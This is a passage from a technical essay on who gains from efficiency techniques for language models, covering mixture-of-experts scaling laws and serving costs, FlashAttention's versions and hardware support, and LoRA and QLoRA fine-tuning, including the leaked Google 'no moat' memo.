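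Two years later, a mostly Polish group let the amount of training text vary. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained over 100 models on between 16 and 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts. Cutting each expert into G smaller ones and sending every token to G times as many leaves the active parameters unchanged, but gives the router more combinations to choose from. They fitted one formula to the sparse models and another to the dense ones:

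Sparse: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58) / N^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147

Dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3 / N^0.126 + 26.7 / D^0.127

Here N is the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Krajewski and colleagues found the best model size, training length and expert size for each compute budget. A sparse model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matched a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and above 10²⁵ FLOP the dense model needed more than 40 times as much. If a small developer has the first budget and a large developer the second, both gain, but the gap between their effective compute doubles.

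The 40-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. The largest sparse model had 3.7 billion parameters, of which only about 90 million were active with 64 experts. Training it on 130 billion tokens takes less than 10²⁰ FLOP, so 10²⁵ is over 100,000 times beyond the experiments. The direction of this result, too, depends on the third decimal place of an exponent. With the best split between model size and text, the removable part of the loss falls as C^−0.0645 for sparse models and C^−0.0632 for dense ones. Smaller experts add to the gain at large budgets. Recalculating from the rounded coefficients gives a saving that rises from about 20-fold to about 30-fold, which supports the direction more than the exact figure.

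Krajewski and colleagues argued that Clark's team had found a cutoff because large models trained on a fixed amount of text are badly undertrained, and that this affects sparse models more. A fixed training length can explain why the benefit seemed to shrink, but their formulas don't reproduce the cutoff. With 130 billion tokens and full-sized experts, the sparse model's predicted advantage in loss shrinks from about 0.31 at 1 billion active parameters to 0.27 at a trillion, but it never disappears.

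The reversal depends on small differences between fitted exponents, so the best evidence for it is that other researchers found it too. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the Ling team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained over 300 models. The compute-equivalent gain of sparse models over dense ones rose with the compute budget for every sparse design they tested. The gains were usually below tenfold, partly because the team activated a larger share of the experts and partly because they tuned the training settings separately for each budget.

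Tian and colleagues predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and checked it with a larger experiment. They trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The final losses were within 0.01 of each other, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 on a set of tests against 44.0 for the dense one. The sparse model did much worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, scoring 35.7 against 48.0. The experiment confirms a large saving in compute at one compute budget, though a larger dense model trained on less text might have reached the same loss with less compute than the dense model they used.

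Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, also found that savings grow with scale, using over 280 models. Several of them had worked on the 2024 study, so the two results are not fully independent. However, in a theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) derived error bounds that fall at the same rate for sparse and dense models when size is measured in active parameters. Under these bounds, extra experts mainly improve the constant factor, which would make the gain roughly equal for everyone. The bounds describe the worst case, though, and Zoubeirou a Mayaki expects real routers to do better.

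The advantage can vanish in very small models. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,000 experiments, in which sparse models with 10 or 20 million active parameters consistently failed to beat dense ones. Training the 10-million models on 20 times as much text, and the 20-million models on 5 times as much, brought the results close to those of larger models, where routing helped. Routing seems to need a minimum amount of training to be worth using, which is the opposite of a maximum model size above which it stops helping.

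The 2022 formula therefore predicted the wrong direction for developers who train larger models on more text, as nearly all do. Judging by public descriptions of models, no one has tested its cutoff of 937 billion active parameters. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in 2025 but did not release, had 288 billion, among the most of any sparse model a developer has described. Meta also trained it on far more than 130 billion tokens, so even a larger model trained this way would not test the original claim.

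### What a count of FLOP leaves out

Sparse models save computation by using more memory, so the benefit depends on how much memory an actor has. At two bytes per parameter, the sparse model from the Ling experiment takes up 35 gigabytes, and the dense model it was compared with takes up 12. The sparse model needs a seventh of the dense model's computation, but only the dense model fits on an RTX 5090 at that precision.

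Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated how many experts give the lowest loss when the finished model and its working data for 16,000 tokens of text must fit in a given amount of memory. A model with one expert is a dense model.

| Training budget (FLOP) | 24 GB (one gaming card) | 80 GB (one data-center GPU) | 640 GB (eight data-center GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
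| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

At training budgets of 10²³ FLOP or more, the best model for a single gaming card is dense, because when memory is the limit and training compute is plentiful, it is better to use every stored parameter on every token. With eight data-center GPUs, a sparse model is best at every budget. Mixture of experts can therefore suit a cloud provider but not someone with one card, even when a third party pays for the training.

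Sparser models can also take longer to train. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) at Amazon found in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* that sparser models reached a lower loss at every FLOP budget they examined, but the chips spent more time exchanging data and handling many small calculations. They estimated that on 512 GPUs the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per useful FLOP as the least sparse one. With 32 GPUs and five days, the design that looked best judged by FLOPs alone could not finish its planned training, and a less sparse one had a better predicted result.

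Sparse models also need more fresh text. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the total amount of training the same but repeated a smaller collection of text more often. Their smallest dense models could train on the same text about 8 times with little harm, but sparse models began to perform worse at 4 repetitions and fell behind the dense models at 32. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training, a standard way to discourage memorization, kept the sparse models ahead even beyond 64 repetitions, though no method fully made up for the missing text. This need for fresh text can hurt a developer working in a language or field with little text more than a company with trillions of tokens.

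### Who trained sparse models

William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer, the Google researchers behind the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, predicted in their 2021 paper, *Switch Transformers*, that their work would be useful to people without a supercomputer. They wrote that models with as few as two experts beat dense ones and fit easily on commonly available GPUs. For people who could not run the giant model, they suggested training a small dense model to imitate it, which could cut the size by up to 99% and keep about 30% of the improvement in quality.

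The claim about small models was correct in absolute terms. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters. The versions with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense version on the same training budget, and they needed 36% and 61% less computation per token, respectively. But the sparse models that became popular were much larger, and most of their users downloaded them instead of training their own.

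Mistral AI, a French company less than a year old, released the first widely used mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 8x7B, in December 2023. Two of its staff, Arthur Mensch and Diego de las Casas, had worked on the DeepMind study that predicted shrinking returns. Mixtral has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. Mistral reported that it matched or beat Meta's Llama 2 70B on most tests with less than a fifth of the active parameters. It also took up less memory, about 93 gigabytes compared with 140 for Llama.

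Chinese companies then adopted the design for most of their largest open-weight models. The table lists some of these along with Mixtral and an American model, gpt-oss-120b. The memory figures assume half a byte per parameter, a common choice for home use. The last column gives how much data a computer must read from memory to produce one token for one user.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory (GB) | Read per token (GB) |
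|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral AI) | 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 23 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 336 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 31 billion | 3.3 billion | 15 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 59 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 | 20 |

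These companies could train far larger models than their computing budgets would otherwise have allowed. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, was trained with less than a tenth of the computation used for Llama 3.1 405B. Frontier developers also adopted the design. Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts, though most of its closed competitors have published too little to compare. Sparse models clearly helped the Chinese companies in absolute terms, but it is much harder to establish whether those companies also moved closer to the frontier, because the leaders were using the same technique with larger budgets.

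Groups with less money trained some sparse models too. In 2024, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and its partners released OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token. They also published its training data, which Li and colleagues used in their experiments, as did Jha and colleagues.

### Running them at home and in data centers

For a single user, the speed of a language model depends mostly on how fast the computer can read parameters from memory. For each new token, a mixture-of-experts model reads only its active parameters and skips the experts that the router hasn't selected. Such models therefore suit computers with a lot of fairly slow memory. Apple's Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes, which went on sale in March 2025 for about $9,500, reads roughly 800 gigabytes per second. At half a byte per parameter, that limits DeepSeek-V3 to about 44 tokens per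 second. An Apple researcher reported more than 20 in practice. A dense model of the same total size, 671 billion parameters, could not exceed 2.4 tokens per second.

The experts can also be kept in ordinary computer memory, with a graphics card handling the parts of the model that every token needs. In February 2025, Tsinghua University and its partners used their program KTransformers to run DeepSeek's model this way, with a single 24-gigabyte card and 382 gigabytes of ordinary memory. They got about 9 to 14 tokens per second, depending on the setup, which is fast enough to read along.

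Someone who has only a graphics card gains less from mixture of experts. Alibaba's sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B and dense Qwen3-32B both fit on a 24-gigabyte card at half a byte per parameter. The sparse model reads about a tenth as much data per token, so it is much faster, but it scored slightly lower on most of Alibaba's tests. This agrees with the calculation by Ludziejewski and colleagues that a dense model makes the best use of a small memory.

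Cloud providers have an advantage that no home user can match, because they can process many customers' tokens in one batch, reading a parameter once and using it for all of them. A data-center GPU of the kind DeepSeek used can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one parameter, so it needs about 300 tokens per parameter to stay fully busy. For a dense model, a batch of 300 tokens is enough. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, or one in 32, so the provider needs a batch of about 9,600 tokens to give each expert 300.

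If a small provider serves 32 users at once and the router spreads their tokens evenly and independently, the 32 tokens will need about 64% of the experts in each layer. The machine then has to read most of the model but uses each expert it reads for only one or two tokens, whereas it would use every parameter of a dense model for all 32.

DeepSeek solves this by spreading the experts over many machines and pooling its customers' requests. In early 2025, it reported that it used groups of 144 GPUs to generate text and that each eight-GPU machine produced about 14,800 tokens per second. Each customer got 20 to 22 tokens per second, about the same as the owner of a Mac Studio, but each machine could serve about 700 customers at once. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, generating a million tokens costs about $0.30, not counting the machines that process the prompts. The Mac would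 cost about $5 per million tokens even if it ran nonstop for three years on free electricity.

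## FlashAttention: one algorithm for everyone, then versions for particular chips

Unlike a mixture of experts, FlashAttention doesn't change a model's design. It changes only how a chip computes attention, the step in which each token draws on information from other tokens. Tri Dao, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published it with four co-authors in May 2022 and released the code for free. Because the results match those of the ordinary method up to rounding, developers can switch without losing quality. The first version ran on gaming cards as well as data-center chips, but Dao and his collaborators wrote later versions for particular generations of expensive hardware.

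### Why attention was slow

For each token, an attention layer computes three short lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how strongly the first should draw on the second. With N tokens there are N × N scores, which form a matrix S:

S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output O is the average of the values using those weights. Each layer has several heads, which do this computation separately. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of scores.

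Moving data in and out of memory slowed attention more than the arithmetic did. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one on the chip itself. On NVIDIA's A100, a common data-center GPU in 2022, the main memory held 40 gigabytes and moved about 1.5 terabytes per second, while the on-chip memory held about 20 megabytes and moved about 19 terabytes per second. Ordinary programs wrote S to main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote P, and read that back to compute the output. Dao said in an interview for Latent Space's *FlashAttention 2* that this reading and writing took up most of the time.

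Other researchers had tried to speed up attention by skipping or approximating some of the scores. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *FlashAttention* that many of these methods needed less arithmetic but were no faster in practice, because they did little to reduce memory traffic.

### Computing attention in blocks

FlashAttention uses a technique called tiling. It loads a block of queries, keys and values into on-chip memory, computes their scores there, adds their contribution to the output and discards the scores. This is difficult because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, which the program can't finish computing until it has processed every block.

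The solution is a running softmax. For each row, the program keeps the largest score so far, m, and the sum ℓ of e^(s − m) over all scores s so far. When a new block arrives with its own maximum m_b and sum ℓ_b, the program updates both:

m′ = max(m, m_b)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + e^(m_b − m′) ℓ_b

FlashAttention rescales the partial output in the same way. Suppose a row has the scores 1, 2, 4 and 3, split into two blocks of two. The first block has a maximum of m = 2 and a sum of ℓ = e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368. The second has a maximum of 4 and also a sum of 1.368. Rescaling the first sum to the new maximum and adding the second gives 1.368 × e⁻² + 1.368 = 1.553, the same as computing the sum over all four scores at once.

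Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and needs S and P again. Ordinary programs keep these matrices from the forward pass. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the values of m and ℓ, then recomputes the scores block by block. In a test with 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues found that this raised the arithmetic by 13%, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but cut memory traffic from 35.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time by two-thirds, from 35.1 to 11.7 milliseconds. FlashAttention therefore increases the FLOP count, which people often assume it leaves unchanged.

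The memory savings are larger still. At 8,192 tokens, one head's roughly 67 million scores take up 134 megabytes at two bytes each. FlashAttention instead stores two numbers per row, or 16,384 in total. Dao and colleagues measured the memory for a full forward and backward pass with 8 heads and 16 texts at a time. Ordinary attention used 17 gigabytes at 4,096 tokens and ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte card at 8,192. Extrapolation from the shorter lengths suggests it would have needed about 67 gigabytes. FlashAttention needed 1.7 gigabytes at 8,192 tokens, about a fortieth of that estimate.

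Most of the techniques in FlashAttention already existed. NVIDIA researchers had described the running softmax in 2018, and Markus Rabe and Charles Staats of Google had used it to split attention into blocks in late 2021. Dao's team combined the running softmax with a standard engineering method, running all the steps in one program without returning to main memory between them.

### The gains in 2022 and 2023

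Dao and colleagues reported that FlashAttention sped up training by 15% for BERT-large, a language model from 2018, and threefold for GPT-2, from 2019. The figures differ so much mainly because the two models' tests compared FlashAttention with different software. The table gives the training times on eight A100s.

| Model | Hugging Face code | NVIDIA's optimized code | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
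| BERT-large | 55.6 minutes | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| GPT-2 small | 9.5 days | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.0 days | 11.5 days | 6.9 days |

Many researchers used Hugging Face's library by default, while NVIDIA's BERT code had set a speed record. With FlashAttention, a university group using ordinary software could therefore train about three times as fast, while a company with excellent engineers gained between 15% and 70%. On this measure the smaller developer gained more, because the free code replaced engineering work that only some companies could do. FlashAttention also reduced the memory needed to train GPT-2 small from 39 gigabytes to 11 at the same batch size, so training that had required a data-center GPU could fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card.

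The first version had a weakness that mattered most to large developers. It assigned each attention head of each text to one of the A100's 108 processors. A developer who splits a large model across many GPUs and trains it on long texts may have only one text and 8 to 12 heads on each GPU, which leaves most of the processors idle. In a January 2023 post, also titled *FlashAttention*, Dao described a fix that divides each text among several processors. He had developed it while working part-time with Adept, a startup training large models.

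FlashAttention-2, from July 2023, extended this approach and reduced the arithmetic outside matrix multiplication, which is about 16 times slower per operation than matrix multiplication on an A100. Together AI (2023), which Dao had just joined as chief scientist, reported that attention ran twice as fast as in the first version and whole training runs 1.3 times as fast.

### Few predictions about who would gain

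Clear predictions about who would benefit are hard to find. The closest is a sentence in the NeurIPS version of the FlashAttention paper, in a paragraph on societal impact that the June 2022 version lacks. Dao and colleagues wrote that their work may allow "a general community with limited access to computational resources" to train and understand large models. They named a beneficiary but gave no date, model size or budget, so later events can hardly contradict the prediction.

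In his January 2023 post, Dao looked forward to models that could read books, understand long videos and remember a user's earlier conversations. He did not discuss which developers would be able to build them. He later told the Latent Space interviewer that he had not expected FlashAttention to become so popular.

In announcing version 2, Together AI came closer to a forecast for large developers. It reasoned that the improvements could save millions of dollars, because training runs cost tens of millions, and could let models handle twice as much text. In the same announcement, Dao wrote that he had joined the company to make open-source AI more accessible and cost-competitive. The two statements are compatible, although savings on large budgets and wider access benefit different groups.

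FlashAttention was free, did not affect quality and took little work to adopt, so there was no obvious group that it would leave out. This may explain the lack of predictions.

### Adoption and longer contexts

PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, included FlashAttention from March 2023, so many people began using it without installing anything else. By that July, well-known open models such as LLaMA, Falcon, MPT and RedPajama used it, according to Latent Space. Companies also contributed to the code. In the official package's documentation, *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1*, Dao (2026) credits Mistral AI with a variant that attends only to nearby tokens, and engineers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, with a way to make training exactly repeatable.

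Context windows, the amount of text a model can handle at once, grew quickly over the same period. In early 2023 the usual limit was about 2,000 tokens. By July, GPT-4 could handle 32,000, MPT 65,000 and Anthropic's Claude 100,000. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) notes that several production systems supported 128,000 by 2026. At 100,000 tokens, the scores for a single head would take 20 gigabytes, so developers needed a way to avoid storing them. FlashAttention was one way, but Rabe and Staats had published another, and closed developers have rarely disclosed what they use. Longer contexts also required other changes, such as new ways to represent a token's position.

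The hope for people with limited resources came true for small models. The evidence is much weaker for the large models that the paper's sentence was about. Universities still trained very few of them, according to the count by Rahman and colleagues, and a 1.3-fold speedup does not make a training run costing millions of dollars affordable for a university. For a company that can already afford such a run, the speedup would cut a $10 million cost to about $7.7 million. Together AI's figure of millions in savings was therefore reasonable, although developers have not published accounts that would confirm it.

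### Which chips each version supports

Dao and his co-authors warned in 2022 that code written for one generation of GPUs might not transfer to another. The table lists the NVIDIA chips each version supports and its highest reported speed, in trillions of operations per second. Ampere, Hopper and the other names refer to generations of NVIDIA chips.

| Version | Year | Supported NVIDIA chips | Highest speed | Share of chip's maximum |
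|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 | Turing, Ampere (RTX 2080, RTX 3090, A100) | 124 on A100 | 40% |
| 2 | 2023 | Ampere, Ada, Hopper (RTX 3090, RTX 4090, A100, H100) | 230 on A100, 335 on H100 | 74%, 34% |
| 3 | 2024 | Hopper (H100, H800) | 740 on H100 | 75% |
| 4 | 2026 | Hopper, data-center Blackwell (H100, B200) | 1,605 on B200 | 71% |

Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) wrote *FlashAttention-4* for chips on which matrix multiplication had become much faster but other operations had not. From the H100 to the B200, the speed of matrix multiplication more than doubled, but the number of units that compute exponentials stayed the same, so the softmax became a bottleneck. According to the *FlashAttention-4* post on Tri Dao's blog, the new version calculates some exponentials with a polynomial on other parts of the chip. It also skips the rescaling step unless the running maximum has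 risen a lot.

Large companies helped with this work. Meta, xAI and Together AI provided computing power, as did Princeton, and NVIDIA built many of the techniques into its own library, whose latest version is about as fast. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, September 2026) improved on version 4 by another 7.3% on average, again on the B200. Two of its three authors work at Meta.

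People with other hardware often had to use an older version or wait for someone to write a new one. According to Dao's documentation in June 2026, version 2 support for Turing cards was still "coming soon" and their owners should use version 1. Until February 2024, version 2 could not be used to train some models with unusually large attention heads on gaming cards. During installation, a computer with less than 96 gigabytes of memory could run out while compiling the code, and Windows support was uncertain.

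Dao's code ran only on NVIDIA chips in 2023. AMD wrote a version for its GPUs, and the developers of ggml, a library for running models on ordinary computers, applied the same idea to Macs and standard processors. By 2026 the official package supported AMD's MI200 and MI300 data-center chips, and a second version that also covered AMD's gaming cards was still in progress.

Buying a new NVIDIA gaming card did not guarantee access to the newest version. The RTX 5090 belongs to the Blackwell generation, but it lacks the on-chip memory that version 4 uses on the B200. *MpFA* (2026) explains that the two chips need different attention code because they supply data to their arithmetic units differently. In early 2026, RTX 5090 owners apparently still got the best results from version 2, while outside contributors worked on adapting version 4.

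### Whether the benefit depends on scale

Jack Sanderson and colleagues later classed FlashAttention as compute-independent, and the original experiments support this as far as the number of chips is concerned. With FlashAttention, GPT-2 small trained 3.7 times as fast as with Hugging Face's code on one GPU and 3.5 times as fast on eight.

The type of chip makes more difference. Ordinary attention's memory traffic grows with N², while FlashAttention's grows with N²d²/M, where N is the sequence length, d is the length of each query and M is the size of the on-chip memory. A chip with slow main memory benefits more from avoiding traffic, but one with a small on-chip memory has to use smaller blocks, so it avoids less. In Dao and colleagues' tests, FlashAttention made attention 2.5 to 4.5 times as fast on the RTX 3090, a gaming card, and 2 to 4 times as fast on the A100. The gain was smaller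 on the T4, a cheaper data-center card with less on-chip memory.

FlashAttention's memory saving roughly doubles each time the text doubles in length, from about 10-fold at 2,000 tokens to 20-fold at 4,000, but its speedup for attention itself levels off. With the settings that Dao and colleagues used for training, attention ran twice as fast at 128 tokens and 3.3 times as fast at both 1,024 and 4,096. The speedup for whole training runs keeps growing because attention takes up a larger share of the total work as texts get longer. Dao's figures from January 2023 imply that, compared with NVIDIA's code, models of up to 2.7 billion parameters trained about 1.25 times as fast at 2,000 tokens and 2.2 times as fast at 8,000.

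Larger models, by contrast, spend a smaller share of their arithmetic on the scores. In a standard Transformer, computing and using the scores takes about N/(6w) as much arithmetic as the rest of the model, where w is the number of values that represent each token. This ratio is 22% for GPT-2 small, with w = 768 and 1,024 tokens, and 3% for GPT-3, with w = 12,288 and 2,048 tokens. At the text lengths common in 2022, FlashAttention therefore helped people training small models more. The largest developers gained more once they wanted long contexts, because in a model as wide as GPT-3, the scores would take 1.8 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the model at 131,072 tokens.

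The later versions increased the advantage of owning newer chips. With version 2, an H100 computed attention about 1.5 times as fast as an A100. With version 3, it was 3.2 times as fast. This more than doubled the speedup that a company got from upgrading, if it could afford H100s, but a university that kept its A100s got nothing new. The older chips did not become any slower, and version 2 already used 74% of an A100's maximum speed, so there was little left to improve.

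## LoRA: from a way to serve GPT-3 customers to a case for open models

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes fine-tuning cheaper, so it is useful only to someone who already has a trained model. Researchers at Microsoft published it in June 2021 as a way to store and serve many customized copies of GPT-3. Two years later, a Google engineer argued that it would help open-source developers overtake Google and OpenAI.

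### Training two thin matrices

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every number in them. With LoRA, a developer freezes each original matrix W and trains only a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can have. α is a fixed scaling constant. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

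Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8. W has 16,777,216 numbers, while A and B have 32,768 each. The developer trains only 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W contains. After training, the developer can add the correction to W, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. Alternatively, the developer can keep A and B in a small separate file, called an adapter.

In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues reasoned that adapting a model to a task changes it in only a few independent ways, so a low-rank update should be enough. Their tests supported this. On language-understanding tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 91.1 after full fine-tuning and 91.3 after LoRA, which trained only 4.7 million parameters.

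LoRA saves memory because training normally stores more than the parameters. For each parameter it trains, the computer also keeps a gradient, which shows how to change that parameter, and usually two running averages of past gradients. Frozen parameters need none of these. For GPT-3, LoRA reduced the GPU memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to the 350 gigabytes taken up by the frozen model.

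### Many customers for one GPT-3

A reduction to 350 gigabytes did not help someone with a gaming card. The public could not download GPT-3 anyway, but Microsoft had licensed it from OpenAI in 2020. Hu and colleagues presented the cost of deploying many fine-tuned copies as the main problem. Each fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred would need 35 terabytes. With rank 4 and corrections to only two of the attention matrices in each layer, an adapter takes up 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapters and one shared model fit in about 354 gigabytes.

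Speed also mattered for serving customers. An earlier method inserted small extra layers into the model, which the chip had to process one after another. Hu and colleagues found that these layers made a medium-sized GPT-2 21% to 30% slower when processing a single short text. LoRA avoids the delay if the provider adds the correction to the original weights.

The LoRA paper also claimed a wider benefit, that the technique lowered the hardware barrier to entry by up to three times, but it did not specify who would benefit. For GPT-3, this would have meant using five 80-gigabyte GPUs instead of fifteen, so the first obvious beneficiary was a large provider with many customers.

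### Two predictions in 2023

Expectations changed once people could get a good model. Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA in February 2023, and within about a week someone had leaked its weights. By mid-March, the programmer Eric Wang had published code that used LoRA to train LLaMA to follow instructions. The training took a few hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming card.

On May 4, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a Google researcher's leaked memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat, in business slang, is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Love and Metz (2023) identified the researcher in *‘We have no secret sauce’* as Luke Sernau, a Google engineer.

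Sernau argued that almost anyone with an idea could make and share a LoRA adapter, because training one for a popular model size cost about $100 and took less than a day. He also thought adapters could be stacked, so one person could teach a model to follow instructions and others could add dialogue or reasoning. These improvements would accumulate, whereas a company that trained a new giant model would discard the improvements made to its previous one. He therefore expected fast work on small models to eventually make up for their size. He predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good, and that open alternatives would eclipse OpenAI unless it changed its approach.

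The stacking argument has some mathematical basis, because a sum of many low-rank corrections can have a high rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, reaching full rank takes at least 512 corrections of rank 8. This does not establish whether corrections that different people trained for different purposes still work when added together.

Later that month, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) greatly reduced the memory requirement in *QLoRA*. They stored the frozen model at four bits per parameter (explained in the section on quantization) and trained ordinary LoRA matrices on top of it. When the GPU ran short of memory, their program moved the running averages of past gradients to the computer's main memory. The table compares the memory needed for fine-tuning. The figures for LLaMA with ordinary LoRA cover only the frozen parameters, and the 33B model's figure for full fine-tuning assumes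 12 bytes per parameter, the same as for the 65B model.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 1,200 GB | 350 GB | – |
| LLaMA 65B | over 780 GB | at least 130 GB | under 48 GB |
| LLaMA 33B | about 390 GB | at least 65 GB | under 24 GB |

In their paper's broader impacts section, Dettmers and colleagues described QLoRA as "an equalizing factor" that helps close the resource gap between large corporations and small teams with consumer GPUs. They expected fine-tuning to become common, especially among the researchers with the fewest resources. They also thought QLoRA might allow fine-tuning on phones, and estimated that an iPhone 12 Plus could process 3 million tokens overnight while charging.

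As evidence, Dettmers and colleagues offered Guanaco, a family of chatbots they had made from LLaMA. The 33-billion-parameter version took less than 12 hours to train on one gaming card and scored 97.8% of ChatGPT's result on a set of 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. But GPT-4 scored 114.5% on the same scale, and based on human raters' choices, the 65-billion-parameter Guanaco would be expected to beat GPT-4 only about 30% of the time. The same raters put the 7-billion-parameter version slightly above the 33-billion one, which suggests that the test was too noisy to rank similar models. Dettmers and colleagues also called the chatbot benchmarks of the time untrustworthy.

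Patel and Ahmad wrote in their introduction to Sernau's memo that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it. The Decoder, in *Someone at Google thinks open-source AI is winning the race*, cautioned that the memo was probably one employee's opinion. The article also cited a Washington Post report that Google had told its AI researchers in February to stop sharing their work publicly until it was part of a product, nearly the opposite of what Sernau recommended.

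In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions. Roth reports in *That Google memo about having ‘no moat’ in AI was real* that Hassabis had not read it in detail. Hassabis pointed to Google and DeepMind's past breakthroughs and said he would bet on their researchers to produce the next ones over the coming decade.

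### Fine-tuning on a single card

Sernau was right about absolute gain, and so were Dettmers and colleagues. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports that people had made hundreds of thousands of adapters by November of that year, though the count includes adapters for image generators. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes LoRA as the standard way to fine-tune large models and notes that individuals can adapt LLaMA-7B on one 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Sernau deserves less credit for this part of his prediction than Dettmers and colleagues do for theirs, because people were already fine-tuning models at home when he wrote it.

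Even cheap graphics cards can now fine-tune small models. Avinash (2025), in *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on an RTX 4060 with 8 gigabytes of memory. With the best settings, one pass through 5,000 examples took about 16 minutes. At the card's typical power draw, this would use less electricity than boiling a liter of water. Avinash measured only speed and memory, so the experiment does not show that fine-tuning improved the model.

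People who use QLoRA because they have little GPU memory still face slower training. The chip has to unpack the four-bit parameters whenever it uses them, and several studies cited by Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, found that QLoRA trained at 70% to 80% of the speed of ordinary LoRA. A company whose GPUs can hold the unquantized model avoids this slowdown. Islam recovered some of the speed by leaving a fifth of the layers unquantized and adapting only the upper layers. This made training about 11% faster but reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The experiments covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, each on a single 32-gigabyte data-center card.

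The hope of fine-tuning models on phones also came true, though it took work beyond QLoRA. Islam lists several programs, most of them from 2025, that fine-tune language models on real phones.

The largest open-weight models are too big to fine-tune on a consumer GPU, even with LoRA. In July 2026, *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (LMSYS, 2026) described training a LoRA adapter for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the frozen model would fill the memory of at least 44 RTX 5090s. The run used 64 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs, so the people who benefited had access to a data center. Over 12 hours, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. Full fine-tuning would have needed even more hardware. At 12 bytes per parameter, it would have taken about 34 terabytes of memory, nearly twice what those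 64 GPUs hold.

### When an adapter is as good as full fine-tuning

Cheap fine-tuning would do little to reduce inequality if it gave worse results. Dettmers and colleagues found that LoRA with its usual settings, which adapted only some of the attention matrices, performed worse than full fine-tuning on LLaMA 7B, but matched it when they adapted every layer. They lacked the resources to check whether QLoRA also matched full fine-tuning at 33 and 65 billion parameters.

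In September 2025, John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines published a more systematic comparison, *LoRA Without Regret*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case, since a poor choice could make either method look bad. They used two datasets of example answers, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, and measured the loss rather than relying on chatbot tests. They also ran reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an algorithm adjusts it to favor the kinds of answers that earned a reward.

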